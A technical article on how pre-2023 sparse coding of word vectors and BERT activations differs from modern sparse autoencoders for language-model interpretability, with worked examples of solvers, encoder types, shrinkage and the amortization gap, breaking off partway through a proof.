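# Sparse Coding of Language Representations Before 2023 and Modern Sparse Autoencoders: How the Methods Differ

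## Background: word vectors, transformer activations and sparse decomposition

Natural language processing (NLP) systems represent a word as a vector, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Sparse coding, also known as dictionary learning, rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set learned from the vectors themselves. NLP researchers applied it to word vectors from about 2012, and by 2021 to the internal vectors of BERT, a language model from Google. A different community, mechanistic interpretability researchers, who try to work out what computations a neural network performs, now uses sparse coding on large language models, mostly using a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder.

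Sparse coding research before 2023 and modern sparse autoencoder research use the same equation, but they differ in how they compute the weights, which vectors they decompose, how many directions they learn, who names the directions and what counts as success. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, states that the decomposition "is not new". Because the equation is the same, a 2015 finding about sparse word vectors may already answer a current question about a language model, or it may not carry over because one of these choices has changed. Telling which requires comparing the methods choice by choice.

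### Word vectors and activations

The older work starts from static word vectors. The two standard methods for making them, word2vec and GloVe, rely on the idea that the words around a word capture its sense, which *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) traces to the linguist J. R. Firth. Both methods go through a large body of text and adjust one vector per word until words that appear in similar surroundings have similar vectors. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) used GloVe vectors made from 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news text, and word2vec vectors made from about 100 billion words of Google News, each with 300 numbers. Differences between such vectors often follow meaning. For example, subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". After training,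 a word has the same vector in every sentence, so "tie" has one vector whether the text is about clothing, a drawn match or fastening something.

Transformers, the neural networks behind BERT and current large language models, pass text through a stack of layers. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, called its activation, which depends on the surrounding text. The word "apple" starts from the same vector in a recipe and in a phone review but ends up with different activations.

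Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately using a row of units called neurons. Each part adds its output to a running vector for the token, called the residual stream, so the vector after eight layers is the starting vector plus the outputs of those eight layers. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, gave this running sum as their reason to learn a single dictionary across all the layers of BERT. Bricken and colleagues instead decomposed the MLP activations of a small transformer, and named the residual stream as another possible target.

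### Why single coordinates are hard to interpret

The obvious way to interpret a vector is to ask what each of its numbers stands for. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on GloVe by picking a word, finding the coordinates where it has its largest values, and listing the other words with large values there. For "mathematics", the top words on one of these coordinates are "intelligence, government, foreign, security", and those on another are "robes, tito, aviation, backward, dioceses". The first coordinate is also among the top ones for "internet". *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov and Reif, 2016), a paper on a tool for visualising vectors, treats coordinates without a clear meaning as normal and calls finding meaningful directions a goal in itself.

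GloVe and word2vec use their vectors only through inner products, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together. The training objective therefore does not favor aligning a meaning with a single coordinate over aligning it with a direction that combines all 300 coordinates.

MLP neurons are a harder case, because the network applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, which does single out the coordinates. Some neurons have a clear meaning, but many do not. Bricken and colleagues describe one in their small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call this polysemanticity and give superposition as one possible cause. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than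 it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

### The example of "apple"

If meanings lie along directions slanted relative to the coordinate axes, a method that finds those directions should be able to split a word's vector into its meanings. Yun and colleagues illustrate this with "apple", which they write as a weighted sum with weights of 0.22 on "mobile&IT", 0.16 on "fruit", 0.11 on "organism" and 0.09 on "dessert". The remaining 0.42 goes to "other".

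The example comes from *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which decomposed static word vectors. The algorithm does not name the directions it finds, so Zhang and colleagues named each one by looking for what the words with the largest coefficients on it have in common. The list for "mobile&IT" begins with "ipad, iphone, ios, itunes, apple, android", and the list for "fruit" begins with "fruit, fruits, pears, oranges, apples". The text they used does not distinguish capital letters, so Apple the company and the fruit shared a vector, and the decomposition separates the two meanings.

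The numbers must be shares of the total rather than raw coefficients. They add up to exactly 1, while the GloVe vectors in Zhang and colleagues' study have an average length of about 7.2 and each learned direction has length 1, so raw coefficients this small could not rebuild a typical vector. The largest share, 0.42, is labelled "other" and combines the smaller components that did not fit in the original figure. The four named senses make up the remaining 58% of "apple".

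### The shared equation

Let x be the vector to decompose, with n numbers. Place the learned directions side by side as the columns of a matrix D, the dictionary, with n rows and m columns. The code a is a list of m coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Then

x ≈ Da = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

A feature is one direction dᵢ together with its coefficient aᵢ; older papers use the terms basis vector, atom or factor. The number of non-zero coefficients in a code is its L0. A dictionary is overcomplete when m is larger than n, and the ratio m/n is the expansion factor. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) turned 300-dimensional GloVe vectors into codes with 3,000 entries, an expansion factor of 10. On average, 91% of the entries were zero, so the average L0 was about 270.

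To learn the dictionary, an algorithm looks for the D and the codes that make the following quantity as small as possible, summed over all the vectors:

‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, x could be reconstructed exactly without learning anything from the data, by making 300 of the columns the 300 coordinate axes and using the entries of x as their coefficients.

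Penalising L0 would express the aim more directly, but finding the best small subset of features is NP-hard, so an exact search through a large dictionary is impractical. L1 is a substitute that an optimiser can handle and that still drives many coefficients to exactly zero. However, rescaling can lower the L1 penalty without making the coefficients sparser. Multiplying a column of D by ten and dividing its coefficient by ten leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts that feature's penalty to a tenth. Faruqui and colleagues prevented this by also penalising the size of D, and Bricken and colleagues by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

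The papers write all this in different letters and do not all use L1:

| Work | Vector | Dictionary | Code | What keeps the code sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | word vector x | D | a | L1 penalty |
| Arora and colleagues | word vector v | atoms A₁ … Aₘ | α | at most k non-zero entries |
| Subramanian and colleagues | word vector X | output weights W | Z | a penalty on features in use too often, and a push of each value towards 0 or 1 |
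| Yun and colleagues | BERT activation x | Φ | α | non-negative sparse coding |
| Bricken and colleagues | MLP activation x | directions dᵢ, plus a fixed offset b | f(x) | L1 penalty |

Subramanian and colleagues tried an L1 penalty but abandoned it. To get features as coherent as those from their own penalties, they had to raise the L1 weight λ so far that reconstruction got worse.

### Why sparsity makes the problem solvable

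Reconstruction alone cannot determine the code when the dictionary is overcomplete. For example, a dictionary in the plane (n = 2) might contain three directions of length 1: east, north and north-east. A vector that goes one unit east and one unit north can be rebuilt exactly from one unit of "east" plus one of "north", from about 1.41 units of "north-east" alone, or from any blend of the two, so there are infinitely many exact codes. Only the "north-east" code has a single non-zero coefficient, so requiring the fewest non-zero coefficients selects it. The L1 penalty selects the same code, because the absolute values of its coefficients sum to about 1.41 and those of every other exact code sum to more.

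Arora and colleagues argued that the vector for "tie" is a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had. They pointed out that infinitely many sets of sense vectors would give the same sum, even if the weights were known, so they added two restrictions. Each word may use at most k directions, called atoms, and there are only about 2,000 atoms, far fewer than words, so each atom must be shared by many words. For example, an atom that accounts for the clothing sense of "tie" must also help represent "shoe" and "jacket".

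Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies when such a recovery works. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) states that a code with K non-zero entries out of m can be recovered with high probability from n numbers if n exceeds K·log(m/K), up to a constant factor. For 300 numbers and 3,000 features, this allows a K of about 80, leaving out the constant and using natural logarithms. The codes of Faruqui and colleagues have roughly 270 non-zero entries, well above that limit. Compressed sensing therefore does not guarantee that theirs is the only code that fits, and the case for it has to rest on other evidence, such as whether people can make sense of the features.

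The theorem also assumes that D is known. In practice, researchers have to learn D and the codes together, with either an iterative solver or a trained encoder. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Conjecture, 2022) shows that this can succeed under favourable conditions. The researchers generated artificial vectors from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions, with only a few directions active in each vector. A one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the original directions. The results on the MLP activations of a small language model looked different enough that the researchers called for more experiments before drawing conclusions. Unlike the artificial data, which were sparse by construction, a real model's activations are only assumed to be sparse, and nobody has a list of the true features to check the results against.

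### Two bodies of work

The work on word vectors in this comparison begins with *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012). Faruqui and colleagues followed in 2015. Arora and colleagues circulated their paper in 2016 and Subramanian and colleagues theirs in 2017, though later authors usually cite both by their 2018 publication dates. Zhang and colleagues followed in 2019, and Yun and colleagues applied the method to BERT in 2021.

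Interpretability work on sparse autoencoders starts with a 2022 Conjecture report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who were responding to Anthropic's work on superposition earlier that year. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues posted their preprint in September 2023 (it is often cited under Cunningham's name), and Bricken and colleagues published in October. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied them to GPT-4. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), these two groups were the first to apply them to their companies' own latest models.

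The year 2023 is a convenient but inexact boundary between earlier sparse coding of language representations and modern sparse autoencoders. Well before then, Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units on GloVe and word2vec vectors. Yun and colleagues had used dictionary learning to decompose activations from a 12-layer BERT before 2023. The mathematics also predates its use on language. Bruno Olshausen, whose 1996 and 1997 papers with David Field are the usual reference for sparse coding in neuroscience, co-authored both the Yun paper and a paper by Zhang and colleagues on word vectors. Klindt and colleagues list both lines of work in a single table covering 1989 to 2024. They mistakenly describe the Zhang paper as a study of contextual vectors from models like BERT, but it used GloVe, fastText and word2vec, which are all static.

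## Computing a sparse code: iterative solvers and trained encoders

The equation x ≈ Da does not specify how to compute the code a for a given vector x. Most researchers who decomposed word vectors used an iterative solver, an algorithm that, for each vector, starts from a rough code and repeatedly improves it using the dictionary. Yun and colleagues did the same for BERT. A sparse autoencoder instead has an encoder with fixed weights that turns a vector into a code in a single pass. This encoder is called amortized because the computation used to train it once is spread over all later vectors. The choice between a solver and an encoder affects which features are active, how large their coefficients are and how much computation each new vector needs.

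### One free code per word

Faruqui and colleagues searched for the dictionary and all the codes together, by minimising

Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁ ) + τ‖D‖²

where i runs over the words of the vocabulary. The last term is an L2 penalty on D, the sum of its squared entries. For the GloVe vectors its weight τ was only 0.00001, against 1 for λ. Faruqui and colleagues tuned τ so that the columns of D came out with a length near 1.

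Every word has its own list of coefficients aᵢ. Each entry is a free parameter that the optimiser adjusts directly, as it does the entries of D, instead of computing aᵢ from xᵢ with a formula. The number of parameters therefore grows with the vocabulary. With 100,000 words and 1,000 features, the codes have about 100 million entries, a figure Faruqui and colleagues give for a variant with binary codes. A dictionary of 1,000 directions with 300 numbers each has 300,000 entries.

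Faruqui and colleagues optimised with AdaGrad, a form of gradient descent that gives each parameter its own step size and shortens the steps of parameters whose past gradients were large. On its own, this would not have produced sparse codes. The L1 penalty pushes every positive coefficient down by the same amount per step, however small the coefficient already is. Suppose that amount is 0.05 and a coefficient the reconstruction does not need is at 0.03. The next step takes it to −0.02, where the penalty pushes upwards, and the following step returns it to 0.03. Smaller steps make the swings smaller, but the coefficient still does not land on zero. Faruqui and colleagues note that plain stochastic subgradient descent does not reach sparse solutions in bounded time.

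Their remedy was regularized dual averaging. For each coefficient, the algorithm keeps ḡ, the average of all past gradients of the reconstruction error, leaving the penalties out. It then sets the coefficient afresh:

a = 0 if |ḡ| ≤ λ

a = −sign(ḡ) · (ηt/√G) · (|ḡ| − λ) otherwise

Here t is the number of steps so far, η is the learning rate and G is the sum of the squared gradients. A coefficient is therefore exactly zero unless the average gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to it is larger than λ in absolute value. To produce non-negative codes, the algorithm also sets every negative result to zero.

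### Alternating between the codes and the dictionary

Minimising over D and the codes together is non-convex, but finding either one is much easier when the other is held fixed. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025), a paper on sparse autoencoders, gives this as the motivation for K-SVD, the algorithm Arora and colleagues used to find word senses.

K-SVD's coding step uses a greedy matching pursuit algorithm. For each vector, the algorithm finds the direction with the largest inner product, adds it to the code, and refits the coefficients of all the chosen directions by least squares. It then repeats the search on the residual, the part of the vector not yet explained, until it has chosen k directions. The dictionary step updates one column at a time. For column dⱼ, it takes only the vectors whose codes use dⱼ and subtracts the contributions of all the other columns. It then uses a singular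 value decomposition (the SVD of the name) to replace dⱼ and its coefficients with the single direction and coefficients that best fit the residuals. The limit of k makes the codes sparse without any penalty on the size of the coefficients. The method's weakness is that the greedy step cannot remove a direction once it has chosen it.

Yun and colleagues kept the L1 penalty and used FISTA, a faster version of ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, a 2024 paper, writes out ISTA for the objective ½‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁. In the notation used here, one step is

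a ← S( a + s·Dᵀ(x − Da) )

The step computes the reconstruction error x − Da for the current code a, takes its inner product with every direction, and adds a fraction s of each result to the corresponding coefficient. The function S then moves every coefficient towards zero by sλ and sets any that would cross zero to exactly zero. For non-negative codes, S also sets negative coefficients to zero.

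In a small example, the dictionary has two overlapping directions in the plane, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6). The input is x = d₂, so the ideal code uses d₂ alone. The parameters are λ = 0.1 and s = 0.5. ISTA converges if s is at most 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. Here L is 1.8, so 0.5 is small enough. When the code starts at zero, the scores are 0.8 for d₁ and 1.0 for d₂. Multiplying by s gives 0.4 and 0.5, and subtracting sλ = 0.05 leaves (0.35, 0.45). Both features are active after this step because d₁ overlaps with d₂ and so also scores well on x.

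The second step starts from the reconstruction (0.71, 0.27) and the error (0.09, 0.33). The error scores 0.09 against d₁ and 0.27 against d₂, and the code becomes (0.345, 0.535). The coefficient of d₁ keeps falling because d₂ accounts for more and more of what d₁ had scored on. After ten steps the code is about (0.12, 0.77). At step 21 the coefficient of d₁ becomes exactly zero, and the coefficient of d₂ then climbs to its final value of 0.9.

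*Ada-LISTA* (2020), a paper on faster solvers, likens FISTA to the momentum method, in which each step keeps some of the previous step's movement. Yun and colleagues ran FISTA on batches of 200 activations with the dictionary held fixed. It usually converged within 300 steps, but they ran 1,000 to avoid numerical problems. They tried values of λ from 0.03 to 3 and chose 0.27. After each batch, they updated the dictionary once, using an approximate second-order method that kept each column's length at most 1. They gave frequent tokens less weight in this update so that "the" and "a" would not dominate it.

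They repeated this for 200,000 batches (40 million activations), which took about two days on one Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card, or roughly 230 activations per second.

### The sparse autoencoder

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study of Claude 3 Sonnet, replaced the free codes with a formula. Their encoder computes the coefficient of feature i as

fᵢ(x) = ReLU( wᵢ·x + cᵢ )

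where wᵢ is a learned row of weights, cᵢ a learned offset, and ReLU a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder is linear, as in the older methods, with a learned offset b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

over the activations. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder weights, the directions and the offsets together, and no inner loop refines any code. Templeton and colleagues used each activation only once in training. A free code for each activation would have been useless in this setting, because the optimiser never returns to it.

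The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, stops the optimiser from lowering the penalty by shrinking fᵢ(x) and lengthening dᵢ to compensate. Templeton and colleagues report the product fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ‖ as the feature's activation.

Zhu and colleagues relate this encoder to the older solvers. One ISTA step of size 1, starting from a code of zeros, gives the thresholded value of Dᵀx − Dᵀb. Replacing Dᵀ with a separate learned matrix and −Dᵀb with a learned offset turns this into the ReLU encoder. A sparse autoencoder therefore computes one step of an iterative solver, with weights that training can adjust to make up for the missing steps.

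In the two-direction example with x = d₂, an encoder whose rows equal the directions, with an offset of −0.1, gives (0.8 − 0.1, 1.0 − 0.1) = (0.7, 0.9). Both features are active, and the reconstruction is (1.42, 0.54) instead of (0.8, 0.6). Training can find better rows. Rows (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) give scores of 0 and 1, and after the offset the code is (0, 0.9), the same as the solver's. These rows form the inverse of the dictionary matrix. This inverse exists because the dictionary has two independent directions in a two-dimensional plane.

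Adding a third direction, d₃ = (0, 1), rules out this solution, because now d₂ = 0.8·d₁ + 0.6·d₃. For any encoder row, feature 2's score on d₂ must therefore equal 0.8 times its score on d₁ plus 0.6 times its score on d₃. With the same offset of −0.1, feature 2 stays at zero on d₁ and d₃ only if both of those scores are at most 0.1. The score on d₂ is then at most 0.14, so the coefficient is at most 0.04, when it should be 0.9. Larger weights and a larger offset can fix this case, since scores of 2.25 on both d₁ and d₃ with an offset of −2.25 give a coefficient of 0.9 on d₂. But the same encoder gives feature 2 a coefficient of zero when d₂ is present at half strength. The iterative solver handles both cases, giving 0.9 at full strength and 0.4 at half strength.

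Every overcomplete dictionary contains dependencies of this kind, because an n-dimensional space has at most n linearly independent directions. They do the most harm when overlapping features are active together or at varying strengths, so the harm in a real model depends on its activations and has to be measured.

### Shrinkage and the encoders of 2024

Even the fully converged solver returns 0.9 in the example, although x is exactly 1 times d₂, because 0.9 minimizes the objective. Raising the coefficient to 1 would lower the error term by 0.005 but raise the penalty by 0.01. In general, when a single feature is active, the L1 penalty lowers its coefficient by a constant amount, or sets it to zero if it was smaller than that amount.

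The loss of Templeton and colleagues has no factor ½ before the error, so the best coefficient for a lone feature lies λ/2 below its true value. They used λ = 5, which gives a shortfall of 2.5 on a scale where the average squared length of an activation equals its number of dimensions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the 2024 paper by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, describes this shortfall as a bias that shrinks all positive activations towards zero.

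The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, so the codes of Faruqui and colleagues and of Yun and colleagues have it too. It mattered less to people who used sparse word vectors as input to another program. *Sparse Coding of Neural Word Embeddings for Multilingual Sequence Labeling* (Berend, 2016), for example, kept only the positions and signs of the non-zero coefficients. The sizes of the coefficients do matter in a test that researchers often run on language models, in which they put the reconstructed activation back into the model and measure how much its predictions worsen.

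In 2024 researchers proposed several encoders that avoid shrinkage. The TopK encoder from Gao and colleagues computes a score for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Because this fixes L0 directly, the training loss is the reconstruction error with no L1 term. Gao and colleagues report that TopK autoencoders reconstruct better than ReLU autoencoders at equal sparsity, by a margin that grows with autoencoder size.

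Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced gated and JumpReLU encoders in the same year. A gated encoder computes whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first computation, so it does not shrink the coefficient of an active feature. An on/off decision provides no useful gradient, so training also reconstructs x from the raw gate values and uses the reconstruction error to adjust the gate. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) removed this extra reconstruction term from their own gated design, and 98% of the features ended up never active.

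A JumpReLU encoder sets scores below a threshold θ to zero and leaves scores above θ unchanged. A ReLU with a negative offset also sets low scores to zero, but it lowers the remaining scores by the size of the offset.

Zhu and colleagues derive these activation functions from the same single solver step. An L1 penalty leads to ReLU, a penalty on the number of active features leads to JumpReLU with a threshold of √(2λ), and a hard limit on that number leads to TopK. Applying each method to x = d₂ in the two-direction example, with λ = 0.1 and encoder rows equal to the directions, gives the following codes:

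| Method | Code for (d₁, d₂) | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU encoder, offset −0.1 | (0.7, 0.9) | 0.39 |
| JumpReLU encoder, threshold 0.45 | (0.8, 1.0) | 0.64 |
| TopK encoder, k = 1 | (0, 1.0) | 0 |
| ISTA, run to convergence | (0, 0.9) | 0.01 |
| Matching pursuit, k = 1 | (0, 1.0) | 0 |

JumpReLU removes the shrinkage, but the error grows because d₁ is still wrongly active and now has a larger coefficient. An encoder that removes shrinkage still needs trained rows or a higher threshold to deal with overlap.

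TopK does well here because k happens to match the number of true features, but it can fail in three dimensions. Let x be d₂ plus 0.5 times a new direction d₄ that is perpendicular to both d₁ and d₂. The scores are 0.8 for d₁, 1.0 for d₂ and 0.5 for d₄, so with k = 2 the TopK encoder keeps d₁ and d₂ and drops d₄. Matching pursuit picks d₂ first and subtracts it. The remainder is perpendicular to d₁, so it picks d₄ next. With only three directions in three dimensions, training could again find encoder rows that avoid the mistake, but this is not always possible with a larger dictionary.

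Later papers continue to use the 2024 designs. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) used TopK, citing easier training and better reconstruction than a ReLU autoencoder. Zhu and colleagues compared their method with TopK and JumpReLU, and Wieciech and colleagues trained gated autoencoders as a baseline in 2026.

Both of these groups object that the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders do not allow negative coefficients. An axis such as male–female then needs two features, one for each end. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the k scores with the largest absolute values, positive or negative. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues allowed signed coefficients by default and treated non-negativity as an option.

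The evidence that signs make features more meaningful is mixed. Wieciech and colleagues compared signed autoencoders with gated ones twice as wide, at three positions inside each of two language models. The signed ones reconstructed the activations at least as well in three of the six cases and nearly as well in the rest. In a blinded check, however, a judge could rarely name opposite meanings for the two sides of a signed feature.

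### Trained encoders before 2023

The idea of training a function to produce sparse codes comes from image recognition. Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues (2006), in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, trained a linear encoder and a linear decoder with a sparse, overcomplete code on handwritten digits and image patches. Predictive sparse decomposition, a 2008 method, developed the idea further. Lecture slides by LeCun (2010) give its training procedure as a loop over four steps:

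1. Compute a first code with the encoder.
2. Improve the code with an iterative solver, which minimises the reconstruction error, the L1 penalty and the distance between the code and the encoder's output.
3. Adjust the decoder to reduce the reconstruction error.
4. Adjust the encoder so that its output comes closer to the improved code.

Training still needs a solver, but afterwards the encoder computes codes without one. *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition* (2010), which presents the method, reports that the encoder was over 100 times faster than the fastest sparse solver and that its codes gave better object recognition accuracy than the optimal codes. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review, suggests that approximate codes might have an advantage because exact codes are highly non-smooth functions of the input, while the distance term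 in step 2 favours codes that a smooth function can nearly compute.

LeCun's research page at NYU says that the simple encoder, a linear map followed by a sigmoid and a scaling, generally does not produce sparse codes. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, therefore built the encoder in the shape of the solver. Their learned ISTA runs a small, fixed number of steps of the form

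a ← S( Wx + Ma )

and learns W, M and the threshold from data. Ordinary ISTA has the same form, with W = sDᵀ and M = I − sDᵀD. In the two-direction example, the off-diagonal entries of M are −0.4, so each unit of activity on d₂ lowers the next value of d₁ by 0.4. Gregor and LeCun call this effect explaining away: a feature that already accounts for part of the input reduces the coefficients of its competitors. A ReLU encoder has no matrix M, and it computes each feature's coefficient without reference to the others. A second version of their method, modelled on a coordinate descent solver, reached the same approximation error as that solver with a tenth of the computation.

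Gregor and LeCun trained their encoder to imitate codes that a solver had already computed. *Learned Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2017) describes a later variant that is instead trained to minimise the sparse coding objective directly. This variant is closer to a modern sparse autoencoder, though it has extra steps.

In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) used a simpler method that kept the k highest activities of a linear encoder, without iteration. They tested it on images and recommended it for large problems where conventional sparse coding algorithms are too slow. Gao and colleagues used the same design, which they credit to Makhzani and Frey, for the TopK encoder they trained on language models in 2024.

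Language researchers were using trained encoders by 2017, when Subramanian and colleagues trained the autoencoder SPINE on word vectors. Its encoder multiplies the word vector by a weight matrix, adds an offset and applies a ReLU capped at 1, so every coefficient lies between 0 and 1. A linear decoder reconstructs the vector. Adding random noise to the input during training made the codes 6% sparser at a similar reconstruction error.

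Subramanian and colleagues called their model k-sparse, but unlike Makhzani and Frey's, it has no hard limit on the number of active features. One penalty applies to each feature whose average activity over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15. By itself, this would allow a feature to have the value 0.15 on every word, which is not sparse. A second penalty, the sum of a(1 − a) over all the coefficients, is zero when a is 0 or 1 and largest when a is 0.5. Adding it made the codes 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec at comparable reconstruction error.

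This second penalty pushes coefficients above 0.5 upwards, so unlike L1 it does not shrink the strong ones, though they cannot exceed 1. Subramanian and colleagues also objected that L1 does not account for how activity is spread across features. With two features, the L1 penalty is the same whether one is active on every word and the other on none, or each is active on half the words. Their average-activity penalty differs between the two cases.

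Both trained encoders and iterative solvers were available to language researchers before 2023. Solvers were more common then and encoders are more common now, but both have been in use throughout. For example, DB-KSVD, a 2025 method, applies K-SVD's alternating procedure to transformer activations.

### New vectors and unseen words

Each ISTA or FISTA step multiplies once by D, to reconstruct the vector, and once by Dᵀ, to compare the error with each dictionary element. Yun and colleagues run 1,000 steps, which is about 2,000 matrix multiplications per vector. A ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK encoder needs one, and learned ISTA needs a number in between that depends on how many steps it has.

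The difference hardly matters for a vocabulary of 17,000 words, because each word needs only one code, which the researchers can store. But language models produce a new activation for every token they process. Wieciech and colleagues saved activations from 250,000 passages of 128 tokens for each model, or 32 million vectors at each position they studied. Computing codes for the vectors at one position would take about 38 hours at the BERT run's speed of 230 vectors per second. This estimate is rough because the BERT run used an old graphics card and its time included the dictionary updates.

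Faruqui and colleagues' training procedure produces codes only for the words in the training matrix, so a word added later has no code. The learned dictionary D is still usable, and Berend describes how to compute the new word's code by holding D fixed and solving the L1 problem for its vector alone. A trained encoder computes the code in one forward pass.

Neither method helps when a word has no vector. The ready-made word vectors Berend used for 12 languages covered around 90% of the tokens in his test collections for most of the languages, and about five percentage points less for Turkish. In one test, Subramanian and colleagues used zeros for any word outside their chosen 17,000, although their encoder could have processed the other GloVe vectors. BERT avoids such gaps by splitting unfamiliar words into smaller pieces that it has vectors for. New inputs to a sparse autoencoder are usually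 familiar tokens in unfamiliar contexts.

Solvers also have an advantage on inputs unlike the training data. *Ada-LISTA* points out that ordinary solvers make no assumptions about their input, while learned ISTA is fast because it is fitted to the distribution of its training vectors. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder may give a poor code for an activation from an unusual kind of text even if its dictionary contains the right directions, whereas a solver would still find them.

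Templeton and colleagues found some evidence that encoders can work on unfamiliar input. They trained their autoencoders only on activations from text, yet features such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge were also active on relevant images. However, they had picked those features for being easy to interpret, so the result does not show how often an encoder fails on unfamiliar input.

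## What a trained encoder loses compared with an iterative solver

Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary learning methods before choosing a sparse autoencoder, which they call a "weak dictionary learning algorithm". They report that the standard methods had significant problems with overfitting, and they give two reasons for preferring the autoencoder. First, it scales to very large datasets, which they believe are necessary to find the features of a model trained on diverse text. They trained theirs on 8 billion activations. Second, they worry that an iterative solver may be "too strong" and could recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot access.

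A trained encoder is much faster than an iterative solver. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a paper on compressed dictionaries, reports that a trained encoder processed about 1.8 million tokens per second on one graphics card. Orthogonal matching pursuit, the greedy solver that refits its coefficients after every choice, processed 13,000. At those speeds, computing codes for 8 billion activations takes a little over an hour with the encoder and about a week with the solver. A week on one card is not prohibitive, and a method that learns from fewer activations would need less time.

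### The "too strong" argument

Exact compressed sensing is NP-hard, so Bricken and colleagues are confident that neural networks don't perform it. A sparse autoencoder's encoder, like an MLP layer, is a linear map followed by a ReLU, so they expect it to be about as good as the network at recovering features from superposition. If only a much more powerful algorithm can detect a feature, the network may not use that feature, in which case listing it would misdescribe the network.

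This argument assumes that a limit on the network's computation should also apply to the analyst. Suppose the earlier layers add a feature at strength 0.5, and interference from overlapping features makes a neuron in the next layer respond as if the strength were 0.7. An analyst who wants to know what the earlier layers wrote needs the 0.5, which a good solver should estimate more accurately than a trained encoder. To predict the next layer, the analyst can compute the 0.7 from that layer's weights. A sparse autoencoder may give neither number, because it is trained to reconstruct activations sparsely, not to copy the next layer's errors.

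The NP-hardness of exact sparse coding does not separate the two methods either, since FISTA and matching pursuit are fast approximations and a few steps of ISTA amount to a small recurrent network. The remaining concern is that a solver might find directions to which no later layer responds. Researchers can check this by changing a feature's coefficient and measuring the effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues validate their own features this way because the autoencoder's training does not take these effects into account, and the check works equally well on a solver's features.

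The argument also depends on a one-layer encoder being about as powerful as the layers that use the activation. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer, the 512 MLP activations pass through a linear map on their way to the output, so an encoder with a ReLU is more powerful than that map. The largest autoencoder has 131,072 ReLU units, 256 times as many as the MLP has neurons. In a deep model, the encoder can be less powerful than the layers that use the activation, because many later layers use the residual stream and together they could carry out several steps of computation where the encoder has one.

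The remaining assumption is that better recovery makes the features less faithful to the network. Testing this requires measuring how much the encoder loses compared with an iterative solver.

### The amortization gap

For a fixed dictionary D, let ℓ(x, a) be the cost that ISTA minimises, ½‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁. Let a*(x) be the code with the lowest cost, and f(x) the code that the encoder produces. The amortization gap is the average, over the vectors, of

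ℓ(x, f(x)) − ℓ(x, a*(x))

The gap cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the encoder's codes are optimal on essentially every vector. In the earlier example with two overlapping directions, x = d₂ and λ = 0.1, the encoder whose rows equal the directions gives the code (0.7, 0.9), with an objective value of about 0.35. The converged solver gives (0, 0.9), with an objective value of 0.095, so the encoder's value is about 0.26 higher on this vector.

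O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear map followed by a non-linearity cannot close the gap completely, which would require recovering every true code exactly, up to sign. They assume that the vectors are exact sums of at most K ≥ 2 active features, and that there are more features than dimensions (m > n) but few enough active ones for compressed sensing to recover every code.

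Let W be the matrix of encoder weights and G = WD. The entry Gᵢⱼ is then the score of feature i when only feature j is active, at strength 1. Simplified to strengths of 1 and positive signs, the proof has three steps:

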